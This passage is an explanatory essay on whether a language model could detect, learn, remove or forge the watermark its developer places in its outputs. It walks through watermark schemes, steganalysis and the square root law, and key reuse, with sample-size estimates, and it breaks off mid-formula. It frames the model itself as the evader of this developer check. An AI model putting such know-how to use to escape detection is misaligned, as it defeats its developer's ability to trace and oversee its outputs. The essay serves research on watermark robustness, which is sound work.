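# Could an AI model detect and evade the hidden watermarks in its own outputs?

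## What is a hidden mark, and what would it mean for a model to infer one?

A watermark is a signal in a model's output that people do not notice but a detector can find. In text from a language model, it is a slight statistical pattern in the choice of words, with no hidden characters or anything else added. A secret value called the key determines which choices carry the pattern, and anyone who has the key can test a passage for it. Developers want watermarks so they can recognise machine-written text after it has left their servers. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson hoped that a watermark would make it harder to plagiarise, mass-produce propaganda or impersonate someone's writing style. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude now have one.

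Watermark researchers usually study evasion by people, such as students handing in essays, but here the model itself would be the evader. A model may have some information about what it is, how its developer made it and what circumstances it is in, which researchers call situational awareness. With enough of this information, it might infer that its text carries a mark, work out the pattern and write so that the detector misses it. Whether it could do so depends a good deal on at what stage the mark is added to the text.

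### From probabilities to words

Language models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 of them or more, according to Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. At each position the neural network takes in the prompt and all the text so far, and puts out one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

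p_k = exp(l_k) / Σ_i exp(l_i)

where l_k is the logit of token k. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The word "sugary" gets almost no probability, while "overcast" and "grey" both get a fair amount.

The network's computation for that position ends there. Ordinary software on the developer's server then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, a step called sampling, and appends it to the text. The software feeds the longer text back into the network, and the cycle repeats. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can lead to different answers.

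The watermark enters at the draw, or just before it, once the network has computed its logits. Aaronson describes his own scheme as a wrapper placed over the neural net. One sign of this is that on some older Claude models the mark may not be reliable when a user changes the sampling settings, as Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns. (Developers can also train a mark into the network's weights, an option that Dang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, list separately from marks on the logits and marks on the draw.)

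The model receives as input the tokens that the key helped to choose, mixed in with the rest of the text, but never the key itself. Any inference about the mark has to start from those tokens.

A mark also depends on the model having more than one good way to continue the text. After "2 + 2 =" there is only one, and a scheme that pushed the model towards another would make the answer wrong. Entropy measures how much choice the model has at a given point. Where entropy is low, as in exact facts, much computer code or light proofreading, little or no watermark can be embedded.

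### The green-list scheme

The best-studied design comes from Kirchenbauer and colleagues. It goes through these steps for every token:

1. The network computes its logits as usual.
2. The software takes the preceding token, or the preceding few, and combines them with the key in a pseudorandom function. The result looks random to anyone without the key, but the same key and the same preceding tokens always produce the same result.
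3. That result seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green" part and a "red" part. The green share is γ (gamma), for example a half.
4. The software adds a fixed boost δ (delta) to the logit of every green token and applies softmax.
5. It samples the next token from the new probabilities.

The boost multiplies the odds of green against red by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ = 2. If green and red tokens started out with equal total probability, the model now picks green about 88% of the time. If the model was 99% sure of a single token and that token is red, its probability is still about 93% even in the worst case, where every alternative is green. The boost therefore has a large effect when the model has several plausible options and little effect when one token is nearly certain. A cruder version in the same paper bans red tokens, which can stop the model from writing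 "Obama" after "Barack".

The split changes with the preceding tokens, so the same word can be green in one place and red in another, and a reader sees no overall preference for particular words.

Detection is a matter of counting. Someone with the key rebuilds the green list at each position of a passage, without needing the language model at all, and counts how many tokens fall in it. If the writer had no knowledge of the key, each token had a chance γ of being green, so a passage of L tokens should contain about γL of them, with a standard deviation of √(Lγ(1−γ)). The detector's score is the distance from that expectation in standard deviations:

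z = (green count − γL) / √(Lγ(1−γ))

If γ = 0.5 and 120 of a passage's 200 tokens are green, the expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is about 7.1, so z is about 2.8. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call a text watermarked when z exceeds 4, which happens by chance in about three of every 100,000 unmarked texts, so this passage falls short. An 800-token passage with the same green share has 480 green tokens. The expected number is 400 and the standard deviation is about 14.1, so z is about 5.7 and the passage counts as watermarked. The mark is equally strong per token in both passages, but z is higher in the longer one because, at a fixed green share, it grows with the square root of the text's length.

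In the original 2023 experiments on OPT-1.3B, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, passages of about 200 tokens contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages. With half the boost (δ = 1), it caught 76.7%. Most of the passages missed at the higher setting were low-entropy, often because the model was reproducing memorised text. OPT-1.3B is small and now outdated. Larger models tend to concentrate probability on fewer next tokens, and training on human feedback can narrow the range further, as Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. The same boost would therefore probably produce a weaker signal per token in a current model.

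The rule is harder to learn when the function uses more preceding tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000 green lists to learn if it uses one preceding token and 2.5 billion if it uses two. But using more tokens also makes the mark more fragile, because one altered word changes the green lists at several later positions. For the simple version of the scheme, Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest using two or three preceding tokens.

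### Schemes that steer the draw

Aaronson's scheme, which he presented in 2022 while on leave at OpenAI, leaves the probabilities as they are and changes only the source of randomness. Anthropic's explanation compares this to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi, starting at an arbitrary place, instead of rolling a die. The game plays as usual, but someone who knows about pi can tell from the list of moves afterwards where they came from.

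The watermarking software uses a key and the last few tokens to give every candidate for the next token a number u between 0 and 1. It then picks the candidate with the smallest value of −ln(u)/p, where p is the probability that the model gave that candidate. Suppose "grey" has probability 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4, and the key gives them the numbers 0.5 and 0.8. The values are about 1.16 and 0.56, so the software picks "overcast". If the numbers were truly random, this rule would pick "grey" exactly 60% of the time and "overcast" 40%, matching the model's probabilities. The detector recomputes the numbers and checks whether those for the words in the text are suspiciously high. In early tests, a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough to detect the watermark. Aaronson recalls in *Theory and AI Alignment* (2025) that OpenAI never deployed the scheme, partly for fear that customers would dislike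 it and leave.

Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, removed the dependence on preceding tokens. Their key is a long, fixed sequence of random numbers, and the software uses one number per token. With a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, it would write A whenever the next number was no larger than the model's probability for A. Each response starts at a random place in the sequence, because otherwise the same prompt would always get the same answer. To detect the mark, the key holder slides the text along the sequence and looks for a stretch that fits unusually well. Inserting or deleting words changes the fit only a little, so the mark tolerates editing. On two models, the detector still worked on 35 tokens after random edits to 40–50% of them. On a third, Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model with less entropy in its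 responses, only about a quarter of typical responses were detectable. All three models are now out of date, and later work has studied live commercial systems.

Those systems use SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind built for Gemini. Claude uses a version of it. Dathathri and colleagues call its method tournament sampling. The software computes a seed from the key and the most recent tokens (four in their experiments), then uses the seed to give each candidate token a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament. With three rounds, it draws eight tokens from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off. The token with the higher first-round score in each pair survives, and ties are settled at random. Four tokens go on to the second round and two to the third, and the winner becomes the next token in the text. The detector averages the scores of all the tokens in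 a passage. The average should be a half for unmarked text and somewhat higher for marked text. The published experiments mostly used 30 rounds, and a comparison over nearly 20 million live Gemini responses found no loss of quality that users noticed.

### Distortion-free is weaker than undetectable

Kuditipudi and colleagues call a scheme distortion-free when a single output, averaged over all possible keys, has the same distribution as it would without the watermark. This is much weaker than a guarantee that nobody could ever find the mark, as a one-round tournament shows.

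Suppose again that "grey" has probability 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4. The software draws two words and keeps the one with the higher score. If the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0, "overcast" is chosen unless both draws are "grey", which happens 36% of the time, so its probability rises to 0.64. If the scores are reversed, "overcast" is chosen only when both draws are "overcast", which has probability 0.16. In the other two of the four equally likely cases, the scores are equal and the probability stays at 0.40. The average of 0.64, 0.16, 0.40 and 0.40 is exactly the original 0.40, so the scheme is distortion-free.

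But a deployed system does not average over all keys, and it may well use the same key for many outputs (a fixed key). If that key favours "overcast" after these particular words, it raises the word's probability from the model's 40% to 64% for every user, for as long as the key is in use. An outsider can learn nothing about this from one response, but might detect it from a large number of responses in which the same words recur.

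Wang and Shang (2025), in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, use two guessing games to distinguish distortion-free watermarks from undetectable ones. In both, an observer with limited computing power and full access to the unmarked model receives a text and must guess whether it is marked. A scheme is distortion-free if the observer cannot do noticeably better than chance after seeing that one text. In the second game, the observer may first query the marked model with any prompts it likes, as often as its computing power allows. A scheme is undetectable if the observer still cannot do noticeably better than chance. Wang and Shang conclude that the green-list scheme, Aaronson's scheme and the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues do not meet this second standard. Cryptographers have designed schemes that meet it under certain mathematical assumptions, though Wang and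 Shang judge the earlier designs impractical.

There are also grades in between. Dathathri and colleagues distinguish schemes that preserve the distribution of a single token, of a whole response, and of several responses together. The stronger guarantees make the mark harder to detect even with the key, or costlier to compute. For their experiments they chose the middle grade, one whole response, and accepted that different responses to the same prompt would vary somewhat less than they should. The software achieves this by leaving a token unmarked whenever the few tokens before it have already occurred in the same response. Across separate responses a given run of words still tilts the choice in the same direction, so this is where an outsider would have to look. (When Anthropic writes that the pattern is undetectable to the reader, it means a person looking at the text, which is a far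 weaker claim than the cryptographic one.)

### Suspecting, confirming, learning, removing, forging

"Detecting and evading a watermark" covers five different achievements, and evidence for one of them is easily mistaken for evidence of another.

It is possible to suspect that a mark exists without a key or statistical analysis. Anthropic has announced that it marks Claude's text, which gives grounds for suspicion to anyone who has read the announcement and to any model that has it in its training data.

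Confirming the mark is much harder. It is routine for someone with the key and enough text, but an observer without the key has to show that word choices shift with the preceding words in a way that they would not without the mark. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried this on Claude Fable, which Anthropic says is watermarked. A published test that detects SynthID-Text on a small open model found no mark on Claude Fable in any of ten initial set-ups. Using the open model, Desyatirikov showed that the test can miss a mark if the watermarking software counts the words of the prompt as already used, because the software then skips the mark where the test looks for it. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude works this way.

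A redesigned test gathered almost 5,000 responses from Fable and measured how much the rate at which the model chose its favourite word varied between contexts. The range was 0.57, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two sibling models that were unmarked at the time. The planned analysis was still "inconclusive", because Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often in some contexts than in others. An open model with no watermark also had a range of 0.59 on the same test, so a large range does not by itself show that a model is marked.

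A change over time persuaded Desyatirikov that a keyed watermark is the most likely explanation. By November 2026 Anthropic listed the sibling models as marked too. On identical prompts, Sonnet 5 went from 0.12 to 0.47, with a pattern that matched Fable's, while Haiku 4.5 hardly moved. Desyatirikov still said only "most plausibly", despite knowing the name of the method, having thousands of responses and being able to compare a model before and after marking.

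Learning the rules means being able to predict which words the key favours after which other words. The observer can do this with an approximate table, without recovering the key. For a green-list scheme, the observer could in principle build that table by counting which words follow which in a large amount of marked text. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) treats learning the rules as a separate step that makes the watermark easier to remove and to forge.

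Removal means producing output that keeps its content but no longer triggers the detector. A model can do this without knowing the key or the rules, or even suspecting that there is a mark. Aaronson conceded from the start that a paraphrase by another AI would defeat his scheme. Light editing is less effective. In an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which uses the version that bans red tokens, an attacker who knows every green list changes 200 tokens of a 1,000-token text to do the most damage, and the text still scores about 6.3, high enough to detect. Knowing the rules does help with rewriting. On long texts with a green-list mark, Jovanović and colleagues raised an automatic paraphraser's success rate from almost nothing to over 80% by telling it, in effect, which words to avoid. That was in 2024, on models since superseded, and they knew of no text watermark in commercial use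 at the time. Their experiments did not cover marks of the SynthID-Text kind, which Gemini and Claude now use.

If a watermarked model rewrites its own text to remove the mark, the sampling software that marked the original also marks the rewrite. An outside attacker does not have this problem. Anthropic notes that a translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word of it, and the same is true of a full paraphrase.

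Forging a watermark means producing output that triggers the detector without having the key, which would make the task trivial. The forger needs to know at least part of the watermark's rules. Dang and colleagues note that such attacks work only on some kinds of watermark and typically take many queries. A model whose outputs all carry a mark has no need to forge that mark, but it might have reason to put another model's mark on a text.

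None of the five strictly requires the key, but the key makes confirming and forging a mark easy. An observer without it needs more data.

### What a model would have to observe

Cryptographers assume that the opponent knows how a system works, so security should rest on the key and not on a secret method. This is Kerckhoffs's principle. Jovanović and colleagues apply it to watermarks, granting their attacker every parameter of the scheme except the key. The assumption is sensible for a model too, because the papers on green lists and SynthID-Text are public, and a model trained on much of the internet has quite possibly learned their contents. Secrecy about details does slow an observer down, as Desyatirikov found, since Anthropic has not disclosed how many preceding words the watermark depends on or how often the key changes. But details leak, and a developer who relied on keeping them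 secret would then have little protection left.

Suppose the model knows the method but not the key. In the example of "grey" and "overcast", an observer would need about 67 occasions on which exactly the same few words came before, all from outputs under the same key, to establish with the detector's usual confidence (z = 4) that "overcast" comes up 64% of the time and not 40%. The observer must also know the unmarked figure of 40% fairly precisely, or it cannot tell the watermark from the model's ordinary word preferences. Detection is far easier with the key. With γ = 0.5 and a green share of 60%, 400 tokens of any text reach the same score, because the key identifies which tokens are green at every position.

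Whether a model could infer a hidden mark depends partly on how much marked text it would need to see. Statisticians call the number of observations needed to reach a conclusion with a given reliability its sample complexity. Here, that means how many tokens, from how many outputs under one key, a model would need to tell that its text is marked, and how many more to predict which words the key prefers. It also depends on whether a model, which ordinarily sees one conversation at a time, could ever see that much text and have a good enough idea of what it would have written without the mark.

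## What has steganalysis shown about how much hiding goes unnoticed?

Long before anyone watermarked the output of a language model, researchers were studying how much data it takes to detect a hidden signal in photographs. Steganography is the practice of hiding a message (the payload) in an innocent-looking object (the cover) so that nobody notices there is a message. Steganalysis is the statistical detection of such messages. Its best-known result, the square root law, is that under most realistic conditions the payload that can go unnoticed grows only with the square root of the cover's size. A watermark carries much less information than a message, often only the fact that it is there, but an observer without the key must still do what a steganalyst does and tell marked from unmarked by statistics alone.

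### The prisoners' problem

In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who want to plan an escape, a story retold in *Imperfect Stegosystems* (Filler, 2011). They are in separate cells and may write to each other, but a warden, Eve, reads every letter and will put them in solitary confinement if she finds evidence of a plot. An encrypted letter would look suspicious, so they have to hide the plan inside letters that look ordinary. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, Eve is assumed to know their method but not their key. The theory usually also assumes that she knows the exact statistics of innocent letters.

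With a watermark, the sampling software corresponds to Alice, the developer's detector to Bob, and anyone without the key to Eve, the warden. If the model itself is the warden, it also supplies the covers (the text in which the watermark is hidden), unlike the warden Simmons imagined.

Eve can make two kinds of mistake. She can accuse innocent letters (a false alarm) or let a hidden message through (a miss). In 1998 Christian Cachin proposed a measure of security that limits how well she can do on both, whatever method she uses. It is the KL divergence between covers and marked objects:

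D = Σ_x P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

Here P(x) is the probability of object x among covers, and Q(x) is its probability among marked objects. The logarithm of P(x)/Q(x) is the evidence that one observation gives for "unmarked" over "marked", and D is the average of that evidence, measured in nats. D is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It adds up over independent observations, so a hundred of them give a hundred times the evidence of one.

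D limits every detector because no calculation on the data can increase it. Eve may count letters or train a neural network, but in the end she has to answer yes or no, and the divergence between her answers in the two cases is still at most D. Filler writes this out for a false-alarm rate a and a miss rate b:

a ln( a / (1−b) ) + (1−a) ln( (1−a) / b ) ≤ D

If Eve allows no false alarms, her miss rate is at least e^(−D). With D = 0.1, she misses at least 90% of hidden messages. With D = 4.6, the bound falls to 1%. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2021) uses a bound on the sum of the two error rates, which is at least 1 − √(D/2). For D = 0.1 that is about 0.78, compared with 1 for tossing a coin, so even the best possible detector does only a little better than guessing.

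### Why the safe payload grows with the square root

Suppose that an innocent cover contains many yes-or-no choices that come out "yes" half the time, and that hiding a message raises this to 50% plus a small amount ε. Each "yes" is then slight evidence of hiding, worth ln(1+2ε), or about 2ε. Each "no" is evidence against it of almost exactly the same size. If the two came up equally often they would cancel. What is left over comes from the small excess of "yes" answers, and that excess is itself proportional to ε. The average evidence per choice is therefore proportional to ε times ε:

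(½+ε) ln(1+2ε) + (½−ε) ln(1−2ε) ≈ 2ε²

The total evidence over n choices is about 2nε², so halving the shift ε cuts the evidence to a quarter. To keep that total under a fixed ceiling as n grows, Alice has to shrink ε in proportion to 1/√n. The number of choices she alters is roughly nε, so it grows as √n, and a cover four times as large can safely hold a message only twice as long.

Filler proves this for a simple case. The cover consists of n independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability p. Alice overwrites a share β of them with message bits, which are 1 with some other probability q. The divergence is then approximately

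D ≈ nβ²(p−q)² / (2p(1−p))

With p = 0.4, q = 0.5 and a ceiling of 0.1 nats, Alice can overwrite about 219 bits in a cover of 10,000 bits and about 2,190 in a cover of a million. The cover is a hundred times as large but the message is only ten times as long, so the share she can use drops from 2.2% to 0.22%.

If Alice's share stays constant or falls more slowly than 1/√n, Eve can make both error rates as small as she likes by counting the ones in a large enough cover. If the share falls faster than 1/√n, D goes to zero and every detector's performance approaches guessing.

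Ross Anderson suspected something like this in 1996, writing of the safe share that "the rate might even tend to zero". Andrew Ker proved a version in 2007 for a payload spread over many separate images. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, extended the proof to covers in which each element depends on the one before, as neighbouring pixels do. They still assumed that the hider alters each element independently. Ker conjectured that the law holds more widely, as long as the dependence between elements decays exponentially with distance. A language model's text does not obviously meet that condition, because each token depends on everything before it. But the ε² argument does not rely on these details, and there is little reason to expect text to be an exception.

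### How well the law holds in real images

Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, tested the square root law on photographs with four methods of steganalysis. In the JPEG tests, they hid messages by slightly changing the rounded numbers (coefficients) that a JPEG stores in place of pixels. Their detector computed 274 statistics for each image, and a standard machine-learning classifier learned from examples to tell marked images from unmarked ones. For each image size, from roughly 16,000 to 250,000 usable coefficients, they looked for the largest payload at which the detector's average error stayed at a chosen level. Filler reports that this payload grew as the cover size to the power 0.532 at an error of 10%, and to the power 0.535 at an error of 25%. The law predicts a power of 0.5, whereas a payload proportional to the cover size would have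 given 1.

Vlasov (2019), in *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography*, repeated the JPEG experiment with a better embedding method, which puts its changes where they are hardest to see, and a better detector, which used 22,510 statistics per image. The experiment used one set of 9,539 photographs from a single camera and another of 10,000 from seven cameras. As the images grew, detection got worse if the payload stayed the same and better if the payload grew in proportion to the image. With payloads proportional to √N, where N is the number of pixels, accuracy stayed roughly flat, and with √N·log N it was flatter still. The extra logarithm is expected because the sender can also convey information by choosing which places to alter, and a larger image offers more places.

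According to Vlasov's figures, the detector was still wrong 22% of the time when photographs of 1056 by 792 pixels each carried 36,223 hidden bits, or one bit for every 23 pixels.

Later results fit the law less well. In *A Study on the Invariance in Security Whatever the Dimension of Images*, Planolles, Chaumont and Comby (2023) used the law (with the logarithm) to set payloads for two image sizes and trained a neural network on each. The two networks would have been about equally accurate if the law had held exactly, but one reached 69% on the small images and the other 62% on the large ones. They then switched to another network and adjusted the payloads by trial until it scored about 76% at every size. The payload could grow by a factor of 3.2 from 256 by 256 pixels to 512 by 512, and by a factor of 3.6 from there to 1024 by 1024. Under the law, it would have grown by a factor of about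 2.2 each time.

Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025), in *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, describe a similar departure. In earlier experiments with batches of up to 16,000 images, the safe payload grew in proportion to the batch size raised to a power of about 0.85. The sender had the warden's own detector and used it to find the many images in which a hidden message hardly changed the detector's score, then filled those first. When Dworetzky and Fridrich gave the sender and the warden different detectors, the exponent generally fell, whichever side had the better one.

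The law applies to the best possible detector, and these networks fall short of that. A hider who knows a particular detector's weaknesses can hide more without being noticed. El-Arsh and colleagues calculated a theoretical limit for images that is very small compared with the payloads practical methods use, possibly because nobody has yet built the optimal detector the limit assumes. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (Harmsen and Pearlman, 2008) treats the amount that can be hidden as depending on the detector as much as on the medium. KL divergence therefore gives the smallest amount of data from which any observer could detect the hiding, and a real observer, whether a person or a model, may need far more.

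### How many observations a small bias takes

Suppose an observer knows exactly which yes-or-no choice to test, and the mark raises the frequency of "yes" from 50% to 51%. By the formula above, each observation gives about 2 × 0.01², or 0.0002 nats. The observer needs about 23,000 observations to collect 4.6 nats, which corresponds to a miss rate of roughly 1%. If the mark raises the frequency to 55% instead, the bias is five times as large, so each observation gives 25 times as much information, about 0.005 nats, and about 920 observations are enough.

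These figures are minimums. An observer who counts the "yes" answers needs about 54,000 observations in the first case and 2,200 in the second to be wrong only 1% of the time in either direction.

Someone who holds the key to a green-list watermark can detect it even more easily. In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured a green share of about 80% on a now outdated model, compared with 50% by chance. That difference provides about 0.2 nats of evidence per token, so two dozen tokens provide 4.6 nats.

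None of these numbers applies to an observer without the key, who does not know what to test. Suppose the key raises the probability of "yes" to 51% after half of all possible preceding words and lowers it to 49% after the other half. "Yes" still comes up 50% of the time overall, so an observer who counts every "yes" will find nothing, even in a billion observations. To see the bias, the observer has to group the observations by the preceding words, which leaves only a small part of the data in each group.

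In principle the observer could instead try every possible key and see whether one of them makes the text look strongly biased. Ker (2010) gives a theorem in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* that the square root law holds only if the secret key grows at least in proportion to the payload. With a shorter key, there are so few possible hiding patterns that an accurate detector exists in theory even when the payload obeys the law. Watermark keys are short compared with the amount of text they mark, which suggests that such a detector exists for watermarks too. But the theorem allows the observer unlimited computing power, and a 128-bit key has more than 10^38 possible values, too many for any observer to try. The secrecy of a watermark therefore depends partly on how hard its pattern is to compute, which KL divergence doesn't measure.

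### Hiding without changing the distribution

The square root law assumes that hiding a message changes the statistics of the cover at least slightly. If it changes nothing, D is zero, and so is the total over any number of observations. Eve can only guess, and Alice can send a payload proportional to the number of covers.

Ker lists two ways to achieve this. Alice can do it if she knows the exact probability of every possible cover. Wang and Moulin (2007), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, study schemes of this type, in which marked objects have exactly the same distribution as covers, so no statistical test can reliably tell them apart. One theoretical construction runs a compression program backwards. A perfect compressor would turn typical covers into bits that look random. An encrypted message also looks random, so feeding it into the matching decompressor would produce a typical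 cover. Bob recovers the message by compressing what he receives.

Hopper, Langford and von Ahn showed in 2002 that Alice can also hide messages without knowing the probabilities, provided she can draw as many covers as she likes. She and Bob share a key that labels every possible cover 0 or 1, as if by a coin toss. To send a 1, she draws covers until she gets one labelled 1 and sends that. This takes two draws on average, and each cover she sends looks like any other. Each extra bit she puts into a single cover doubles the number of draws, so 20 bits take about a million. Hopper and colleagues also used a weaker standard than a divergence of zero, requiring only that no observer with realistic computing power can tell her covers from ordinary ones.

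For photographs, both routes are mostly theoretical. Nobody knows the exact distribution of pictures from a camera, and Filler, Ker and Fridrich thought it unlikely that anyone would ever build a perfectly secure system for digital media. In *Reliable Deniable Communication*, Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013) note that some models of steganography allow the hidden message to grow in proportion to the size of the cover, and others only with its square root. They attribute the difference mainly to disagreement about which methods are realistic.

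With a language model, the requirement is easy to meet because the developer has the exact probability of every possible next token and can draw from those probabilities as often as it likes. SynthID-Text's tournament of candidate tokens is similar to Alice's repeated draws. A developer can therefore avoid the square root law, but whether a given watermark does so depends on its design and on how the developer uses the key.

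The law applies to the green-list scheme because its boost changes token probabilities. Under the law, a hider should weaken the signal as the amount of text grows. A developer cannot do that, because its own detector has to recognise a passage of a few hundred tokens. The developer therefore marks every response at the same strength, and the evidence grows in proportion to the text. Ker points out that at a constant rate of hiding, the chance that an observer who knows what to look for will miss the signal shrinks exponentially as the data grows. An observer without the key collects evidence much more slowly, but that evidence also keeps growing as long as the key stays the same.

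Distortion-free schemes are harder to place. For an observer with one output and no key, D is zero. But under a fixed key all the outputs share the same tilt. In the earlier example of "grey" and "overcast", an observer who is watching that spot gains about 0.12 nats each time the same preceding words recur. The divergence is zero for one output and more than zero for the whole collection, so reusing the key brings the scheme under the law. (Cryptographic constructions for text aim to prevent this for any number of outputs, at least against observers with limited computing power.)

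### The need for an unmarked reference

In all of these calculations, the observer knows exactly what unmarked data look like. A real observer has to estimate this, and many steganalysis detectors fail at that step. When a detector trained on images from one source is used on images from another, its error rate usually rises. Researchers call this cover-source mismatch and consider it one of the main reasons detectors that do well in the laboratory do badly in use. A different camera or different image processing changes the statistics of the unmarked images, and this change can easily be larger than the trace of a hidden message.

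Detectors can become less accurate when images differ in size from those they were trained on. Planolles and colleagues cut images of several sizes from one collection of photographs, trying to keep them alike in other respects. A network trained on images 1,024 pixels wide was right on 69.6% of new images of that width but only 60.9% of images 256 pixels wide, where guessing would have given 50%. Another network, trained on images 512 pixels wide, raised false alarms on 29% of unmarked images at 256 pixels and 16% at 1,024. Adjusting the decision threshold for two of the networks did not improve their accuracy on unfamiliar sizes.

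In the example of the 51% choice, an error of one percentage point in the reference rate is as large as the whole signal. If the unmarked rate is really 51% and the observer believes it is 50%, then 23,000 observations will lead the observer to detect a mark that does not exist, and more data will only increase confidence in the mistake. Even an observer with unmarked samples from the right source needs more data than before, because both measurements now have random error. The number of marked observations needed roughly doubles, to about 46,000, and the observer needs an equal number of unmarked ones.

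In covert radio, the amount Alice can hide can depend heavily on how well the warden, Willie, knows the cover, which here is background noise. Alice wants to transmit without Willie noticing that she is transmitting at all. Che and colleagues proved that if Willie knows the exact noise level of his channel, Alice can send only about √n bits in n uses of it. If he knows only that the level lies within a certain range, the amount can grow in proportion to n, because he may take her signal for ordinary noise. Sobers, Bash and colleagues (2016), in *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer*, add that Alice loses this advantage if Willie can measure the noise while she is silent. She regains it if a third transmitter keeps changing the noise level at random, because Willie then can't use those measurements to work out the noise level at the time she may be transmitting.

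For a text watermark, the equivalent of a quiet period is text that the same model wrote with the watermark switched off. Desyatirikov's before-and-after comparison of Claude Sonnet 5 came close to this. That partly explains why it was more persuasive than the comparisons between different models, which suffered from cover-source mismatch. An updated model may also choose its words a little differently, so frequent updates probably make old unmarked text a worse reference, much as the third transmitter does with the noise.

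If a model has been watermarked since its release, outsiders have no period of unmarked output to compare against. But the model's own network computes the unmarked probabilities at every step, before the sampling software applies the key. The reference that steganalysts struggle to obtain is therefore present inside the model, although the model may have no way to keep those probabilities or compare them with the tokens the software then chooses.

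## What changes when the same key is used again and again?

An observer without the key has to combine faint evidence from many outputs, which works only if some feature of the watermark stays the same across them, as it does when the key is fixed. Most of what researchers know about this effect comes from images, where they have studied key reuse for about twenty years.

### What averages out and what remains

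Suppose watermarking software adds the same faint pattern to every image, and the pattern brightens one pixel by one grey level out of 255. If that pixel's brightness varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 50 levels, an observer can learn almost nothing about the pattern from a single image. In the average of n images, however, this variation shrinks to about 50/√n levels, while the pattern still adds one full level. The remaining variation is as large as the pattern after 2,500 images and a tenth as large after 250,000.

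If the software drew a new pattern for every image, the patterns would average out along with the pictures, and collecting more images would not help.

In practice an observer can recover the pattern from far fewer than 2,500 images, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. If the neighbours predict a pixel to within about 5 levels, the noise is ten times smaller and 25 images are enough. An observer who has the unmarked original of an image needs only that one pair, since the difference between the two versions is the pattern.

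Many watermarks are less constant than this, because the key may fix a rule while the mark itself changes with the content of each output. In text, a plain average can then show nothing, so the observer has to group tokens by the words before them. Those words serve the same purpose as a pixel's position in an image, but a given sequence of words recurs much less often than a pixel position.

### One key, 40,000 photographs

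In *Deep learning is a good steganalysis tool when embedding key is reused*, Pibre, Pasquet and colleagues (2015) measured how much a reused key helps a detector. They cut 10,000 greyscale photographs from seven cameras into 40,000 crops of 256 by 256 pixels. They then hid a message in a copy of each crop, using the same key every time. Each message took up 0.4 bits per pixel, or about 26,000 bits per crop. The embedding method, S-UNIWARD, concentrates its changes in textured areas, where they are hard to see.

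Two main kinds of detector learned to tell the copies apart. The older kind computed 34,671 statistics for each image and passed them to a standard classifier. The newer kind was a neural network that worked directly on the filtered pixels. Each trained on 60,000 images, half of them marked, and was tested on 10,000 others. Over ten repetitions, the older method was wrong 24.67% of the time on average and the network 7.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

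The network had learned where the changes were. When Pibre and colleagues counted how often each pixel changed across the collection, they found that some pixels never changed and others changed almost every time. Because the key was reused, this pattern was the same for every image. The older method summarises an image as a whole and discards most information about position, so it could make little use of the pattern. Many networks have a similar weakness because they include a step that merges neighbouring values. Removing that step improved the results by more than eight percentage points.

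When every image had a new key, the map disappeared and the same network was wrong 45.31% of the time. A larger network reduced the error to 38.10%, still much worse than the older method. The network's advantage therefore came from the reused key, not from being a better detector in general.

A further test used 1,008 images from six cameras not used in training. The older method's error rose to 48.29%, a severe case of cover-source mismatch. The network's error was 5.16%, slightly lower than before, because the new photographs had less texture and were easier to judge. The camera affects an image's statistics but not which pixels the key selects. Key reuse can therefore make up for a poor unmarked reference, which caused many of the detectors in the last section to fail.

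Pibre and colleagues point out that this is an extreme case. They used a simulator instead of a full embedding program, and it drew the same sequence of random numbers for every image. In ordinary use the messages would differ, and so would the changes, even if the key stayed the same. They call this reuse a security error, but an easy one to make, because a downloadable version of S-UNIWARD could lead a user into it. The network also had 30,000 labelled pairs of marked and unmarked images, all made with the key it was trying to recognise, which few real observers would have.

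Earlier experiments by Tu-Thach Quach, as described by Pibre and colleagues, did not use the labelled pairs. The observer knew the embedding method, the relative size of the payload and the statistics of unmarked images. The observer also had a collection of images of the same size and knew that they all carried messages embedded with the same key. At a high payload of 0.5 bits per pixel, Quach could locate the hidden data with more than 90% accuracy, using between 100 and 10,000 images depending on the embedding method.

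### How much each marked object leaks

In 2005 François Cayre, Caroline Fontaine and Teddy Furon turned the idea into a general theory. Their starting point in *Watermarking security* (2005) is that every marked object leaks some information about the key, and they define a scheme's security level as the number of marked objects an attacker needs in order to estimate the key successfully. One of their measures of the leak is Fisher information:

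I(θ) = E[ (∂ ln p(y; θ) / ∂θ)² ]

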